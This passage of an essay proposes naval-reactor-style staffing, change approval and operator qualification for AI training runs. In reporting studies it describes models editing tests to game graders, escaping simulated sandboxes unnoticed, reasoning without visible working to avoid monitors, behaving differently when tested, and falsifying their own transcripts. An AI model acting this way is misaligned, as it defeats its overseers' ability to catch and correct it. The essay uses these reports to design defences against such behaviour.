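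In a one-page draft, the engineer describes the exact change, what the grader will receive, how to undo the change and what result would show that it had failed. The engineer also predicts that the share of solutions with edited tests will fall from 4 per cent to below 0.5 per cent, and that honest solutions will remain as common as before.

Two specialists must concur, as they would at Naval Reactors. A specialist in rewards runs the new grader on ten recorded attempts and prints everything the grader receives. The printout includes the model's written reasoning, so the penalty would have repeated Google's mistake. The engineer therefore removes the reasoning from the grader's input.

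A safety specialist objects that the penalty would punish the model for doing tasks that properly require it to update a test. The model could also evade the penalty by leaving the test files alone and changing the setting that selects which tests to run. The engineer drops the penalty and has the grader run a clean copy of the tests that the model cannot see or edit. Because this is a substantial change, the rewards specialist reviews the draft again.

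On Wednesday the team trains two small copies of the model from the same saved weights, one with the old grader and one with the new. Reviewers read 3,000 solutions from the copy trained with the new grader and find no cheating. By the same arithmetic as for accident-free reactor-years, the true rate of cheating could still be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, a full run that scores ten million attempts could reward 10,000 acts of cheating.

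The safety specialist therefore asks for a larger trial, while the engineer thinks the delay would achieve little. Both write down their reasons. On Thursday the approver allows the new grader for 48 hours, during which reviewers must read another 3,000 solutions. The old restriction returns automatically if the reviewers find cheating or do not finish. The approver signs the decision and is accountable for it. The engineer remains responsible for the draft, and each specialist for agreeing to it.

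The run supervisor installs the change during a day shift, with the engineer present, and each new watch gets a briefing on it. The process has taken four days of a 42-day run, most of that time spent finding two faults in a change that had seemed clearly correct on Monday.

If each decision takes two hours, one approver with 32 working hours a week can handle 16 changes. A team that wants to make 50 changes a week would need four approvers, or it would have to make fewer changes. The safety case must list the settings that the operator may adjust without approval, so that an engineer cannot avoid review by calling a new reward a minor setting.

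### The number of people

A post staffed around the clock needs 168 hours of work a week. At 40 hours each, that takes 4.2 people. If a fifth of their paid time goes to training and leave, each has 32 hours for watches, and the post needs 5.25 people. Three posts need 15.75 people, which rounds up to 16. If one in ten candidates fails to qualify, the company must start with about 18 candidates.

Other assumptions give somewhat different totals.

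| Arrangement | Qualified people | Entrants if one in ten fails |
|---|---|---|
| No time for training or leave | 13 | 15 |
| A fifth of paid time for training and leave | 16 | 18 |
| The same, plus a half-hour handover at every shift change | 17 | 19 |
| A fifth for training and leave, with safety monitors in a separate group | 17 | 19 |
| A fifth for training and leave, with each person qualified for only one post | 18 | 20 |
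| A fifth for training and leave, all three posts for 12 hours a day and one at night | 11 | 13 |

Qualifying everyone for all three posts would reduce the staff needed by a couple of people. But a safety monitor who ran the job last week, and will run it again next week, may be less willing to stop it. Keeping the monitors in a separate group requires only one extra person, which seems worthwhile.

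If a small company is tempted to staff nights with one person, it would be safer to pause the run every night, although that would double the run's length. A person working alone would have to understand an alarm, operate the job and decide whether to stop it, with no colleague to notice a mistake or a lapse in attention.

One failure in ten is also optimistic. At the Navy's recent loss rate of about three in ten after boot camp, the company would need 23 entrants to get 16 watchstanders.

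At $1 million a year each, 16 engineers would cost about $1.8 million for six weeks, little more than 1 per cent of the computing bill. Persuading 16 good engineers to work nights would be harder than paying them.

### Reactors and models

The nuclear industry is a common model for proposals about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. Much of this literature concerns weapons, arms races and international bodies, and domestic safety regulation is one of its four themes. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology while AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead AI development, and that experts disagree about AI's risks.

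Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even if the two things compared are not closely alike. It can supply concepts, widen the range of policies people will consider, or show that a rule that worked for nuclear technology would fail for AI. This is a sensible way to treat naval qualification too, but it means testing each borrowed practice against the differences between a training run and a reactor.

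The largest difference is how well people understand the machine. An operator who sees a steam leak can work out that reactor power will rise and roughly how far. Nobody can calculate from a grader which behaviors a model will learn. OpenAI attributes the difficulty of writing rigorous safety cases to "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

An examination for training engineers should therefore test how well they judge their own uncertainty, as well as what they know. An examiner could describe 50 past experiments without their results, then ask the candidate to predict each result and state how confident they are. Predictions made with 90 per cent confidence should be right about nine times in ten. A candidate whose predictions at that level are right only six times in ten may know a lot about models, but would be dangerous in charge of a run.

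The alarm limits also have a weaker basis than a reactor's. Engineers can derive a reactor's temperature limit from the properties of its fuel, but on a training run somebody has to choose how much strange behaviour should trigger an alarm. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends making staff report a dangerous capability well before it reaches the level that would stop the work. The invented company could do the same, for instance by requiring a report at one unexplained network request and a halt at three. Those numbers would be guesses at first, and the crew would have to revise them as event reports came in.

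### General principles or a particular model

The naval schools and prototypes take 48 weeks. If the company produces a new model every eight weeks, it will have produced six more by the time a student on that schedule finishes. Much of what the student learned about the first model would be out of date.

Teaching only general principles would avoid this. A good engineer can learn once why models exploit graders, how training can teach a model to hide its reasoning, and why small trials miss rare behaviour. But general training can give people habits that do not fit the machine they operate, as it did for the former Navy operators at Three Mile Island. A safety monitor who has learned to rely on a model's long written reasoning will be less effective with a model that solves hard problems without writing out its reasoning.

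Fully requalifying watchstanders on each model would keep them up to date but would take too much time. In eight weeks, a watchstander has 64 paid hours for training and leave. If half of those go to leave, 32 remain for training. A two-week requalification takes 80 hours. A two-day one takes 16, which leaves 16 for drills.

The company could therefore combine a 12-week general qualification, valid for two years, with a two-day check on each new model. The qualification would include supervised watches and an oral board with at least one examiner from outside the team. The check would cover the model's known tricks, the false alarms it usually triggers and the systems it can reach, and end with a drill. New tools or a new monitoring system would also require a check, but a new saved copy of the weights would not.

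The model may behave quite differently in week six of a run than it did when the crew studied it in week one, whereas a submarine's reactor changes little during a voyage. The handover between shifts therefore has to include any new behaviour, and the whole crew should read a sample of recent transcripts together every week.

### AI agents as operators

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that developers already use AI systems to speed up AI research. In our hypothetical run, an agent could do most of the training operator's routine work, such as replacing a failed machine at night. The operator would give the agent a written list of permitted commands, and the log would record both the agent and the person who authorised it.

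The agent could halt the run but could not restart it, dismiss an alert or approve a change to the reward. If the agent did something not on its list of permitted actions, investigators would ask the operator what permissions it had and the run's leader why the software let it exceed them. Recording only the operator's name would put the operator in the position of the safety driver in Uber's test car.

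Agents also produce far more text than people can read. Suppose the model makes a million attempts a day and the safety monitors read a random 480 of them. If one attempt in 1,000 contains a particular kind of cheating, the monitors have a 38 per cent chance of reading an example on any given day and a 97 per cent chance within a week. If the cheating occurs in one attempt in 100,000, they have an 18 per cent chance of reading an example during the six weeks, although the model will have done it about 420 times.

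So software has to do most of the reading. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that one frontier agent typically monitors another by checking its actions and written reasoning. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among ten of them is little more evidence than one copy's judgment. A monitor from a different model family would help, and so would the random sample that people read, which can show what kinds of behaviour the software misses.

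Asking a person to approve each of an agent's actions is a weak safeguard if the requests come too fast. At 60 requests an hour, a person has a minute for each and will soon get used to agreeing. The company could insert a few harmful requests and count how many the person refuses. If the person approves most of them, the company should remove the approval step or slow the agent down, because otherwise the log would record checks that nobody really made.

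### What a watchstander can see

The safety monitor's post is useful only if evidence of misbehaviour appears on the screen. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) examined this for AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, using pre-release tests of frontier models. They found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

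*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account from 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without writing any working, solve problems that would take a strong student in mathematics competitions about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could solve only those that would take about 6 minutes. A model with this ability could work out a fairly complicated plan without leaving any trace of it in the text that a safety monitor reads.

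AISI also had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a software monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64 per cent of trials. When it tried, it escaped without raising an alarm 45 per cent of the time, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. Counting refusals, it escaped unnoticed in about one in six trials.

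A person reading the same record of actions would probably miss many of these escapes too. But the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. A strong sandbox therefore also helps the watchstander, because a model has to take more suspicious-looking actions to escape it.

Models also sometimes behave differently when they suspect a test. In 96 per cent of trials in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Casualty drills can avoid this problem because they test the crew, so the model does not have to take part. The company can play back a recording of a real incident on the safety monitor's screen and see how that person responds.

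The records may be unreliable as well. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and could not question the main model. The agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful small-scale falsifications. The training system should therefore write its logs somewhere the model cannot reach, and the safety monitor should compare a sample of transcripts with the separate record of network traffic.

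Monitoring can still be useful. According to OpenAI's report on the intrusion, which Henry quotes, the company's present system would have alerted the security team "more than a day before" the models reached Hugging Face. That system was not running at the time. On the invented run, each safety monitor would begin the shift by sending a harmless test alert through every job and checking that it arrived. This takes a few minutes and requires no special understanding of the model.

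The post may become less valuable over time. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI experiments that measured how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning and how well it controls what it writes, two imperfect signs of how easily people can monitor that reasoning. The results indicate that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. The company should therefore measure how well the safety monitors perform on each new model and be ready to restrict the model further if their performance falls.

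### What a written examination still proves

Until 2021, candidates for an American reactor operator's licence took a separate 50-question exam on general principles such as reactor theory and thermodynamics, with a pass mark of 80 per cent. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, on 14 of these exams.

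The model as released answered 52 per cent of the questions correctly and passed none of the 14 papers. The researchers then trained it on 3,577 questions from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's published question banks, with explanations written by a stronger model. They had removed every question whose wording matched one on the test papers. They also let the model look up passages in the Energy Department's handbooks. It then answered just under 80 per cent correctly and passed 8 papers. Most of the gain came from the practice questions.

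All of this ran on one workstation with no internet connection. The researchers chose a small model because a utility could run it privately, and today's leading models would probably do better. So a candidate who takes such an exam at home with a computer proves almost nothing about what they know.

Eight passes out of 14 is also about what we would expect from candidates with an 80 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, who would pass a 50-question paper 58 per cent of the time. A candidate with a 75 per cent chance still passes about one paper in four and will eventually succeed with enough attempts. The invented company should use a longer paper or limit retakes.

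These papers were easier to prepare for because the commission took 40 of the 50 questions straight from the published bank. Another five were altered bank questions, and five were new. A person with a good memory could pass without understanding much, as the instructors with the Pencil Files probably could have. The papers also left out emergency procedures and plant-specific details, which candidates had to cover in other tests.

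A supervised written section with new questions and no computer still shows that a person remembers the basic ideas without help. Watchstanders need to know these ideas even though they will have an AI assistant on every shift, because the assistant may be what has gone wrong, and someone who knows less than it does cannot tell. For the rest of the examination, the company could match the real job more closely by letting candidates use an assistant with a few errors planted in its answers and scoring them on how many they find.

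The study also suggests why an agent should not qualify by passing a written exam. The same model went from no passes to eight after extra training, and other training could make it worse again. An agent's result therefore applies only to the version that took the exam, whereas a person's licence can reasonably last several years. The exam questions also did not test whether the model would stop when someone told it to.

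### Competition for staff

Naval Reactors can spend a year training a sailor because the sailor has committed to serve for six, but an engineer at an AI company can usually leave within weeks. If four of the 16 watchstanders left each year and replacements took 48 weeks to train, the company would have nearly four people in training on average. With a 12-week course, it would have about one.

Companies could lower this cost by sharing the general examination. An engineer who moved between companies would then need only the two-day check and some supervised watches. But a recognised qualification would also make each employer's best people easier to poach. Drills would be harder to share than examination questions, because a realistic drill for a training run would reveal how a company trains its models. Jeffrey Ding's research on nuclear safety cooperation between countries, as summarised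 by Hatz, found that sharing complex safety technology takes a high degree of trust because each side risks revealing sensitive information.

Competition could also lead the company to treat a good crew as a reason to relax other safeguards. Hatz describes a model of technology races, by Stafford and colleagues, in which spending on safety can increase risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. An executive at the invented company might argue that the run can safely have internet access because 16 qualified people are on the watch bill. The change approver should not accept the crew as a substitute for the sandbox, because the crew's ability to notice an escape depends partly on the sandbox.

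### What a company could adopt now, and how to test it

A company could adopt most of this design without a new law or an agreement with competitors. Within weeks, it could require two people to approve changes to rewards, data, access and system prompts. It could also rehearse halting a run, send test alerts every shift, record the reason for each dismissed alarm and name the person on duty who may halt the run. It probably already employs enough people to staff one watch on its largest run. The 12-week qualification would take longer, and an examiner whom the company cannot overrule would have to come from outside.

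The company should test the examination separately from the permissions to learn which of them helps. It could choose engineers at random to take the examination now and have the rest take it six months later. It could also randomly assign small training jobs to either the existing permissions or the new ones. This would create four combinations, including unqualified engineers under strict permissions and qualified engineers under loose ones.

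Outsiders would then plant 120 harmless faults over the six months, 30 in each combination. Some would resemble Google's misplaced penalty, and others would imitate an escape, a failed monitor or an unauthorised edit. The company would record how many faults the crews caught, how long they took to halt the job, how often they halted it without good reason and how much training time they lost.

Suppose the qualified engineers caught 42 of their 60 faults and the others caught 30 of 60. If qualification made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance in about one trial in 25. The result would be less certain if a few engineers handled most of the faults, so the company should spread the faults across many engineers. It should also compare each engineer's examination score with the number of faults they caught.

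Independent evaluators could plant the faults. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims, such as that monitors cover every internal use of a model and would detect an agent acting outside human control. OpenAI has agreed to a pilot. The same evaluators could test the people who respond to the monitors. AISI could help other companies compare their results, since it wants to develop voluntary good practice with developers and does not seek to impose requirements on them (AISI, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026).

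A crew that knows about the trial will be more alert than usual, so the planted faults should continue at a low rate after the six months end. The faults will also represent only dangers that somebody has already imagined. But the trial could settle some practical questions fairly cheaply. If strict permissions stop most of the faults and qualified engineers catch no more faults than unqualified ones, the company should keep the permissions and redesign or drop the examination.
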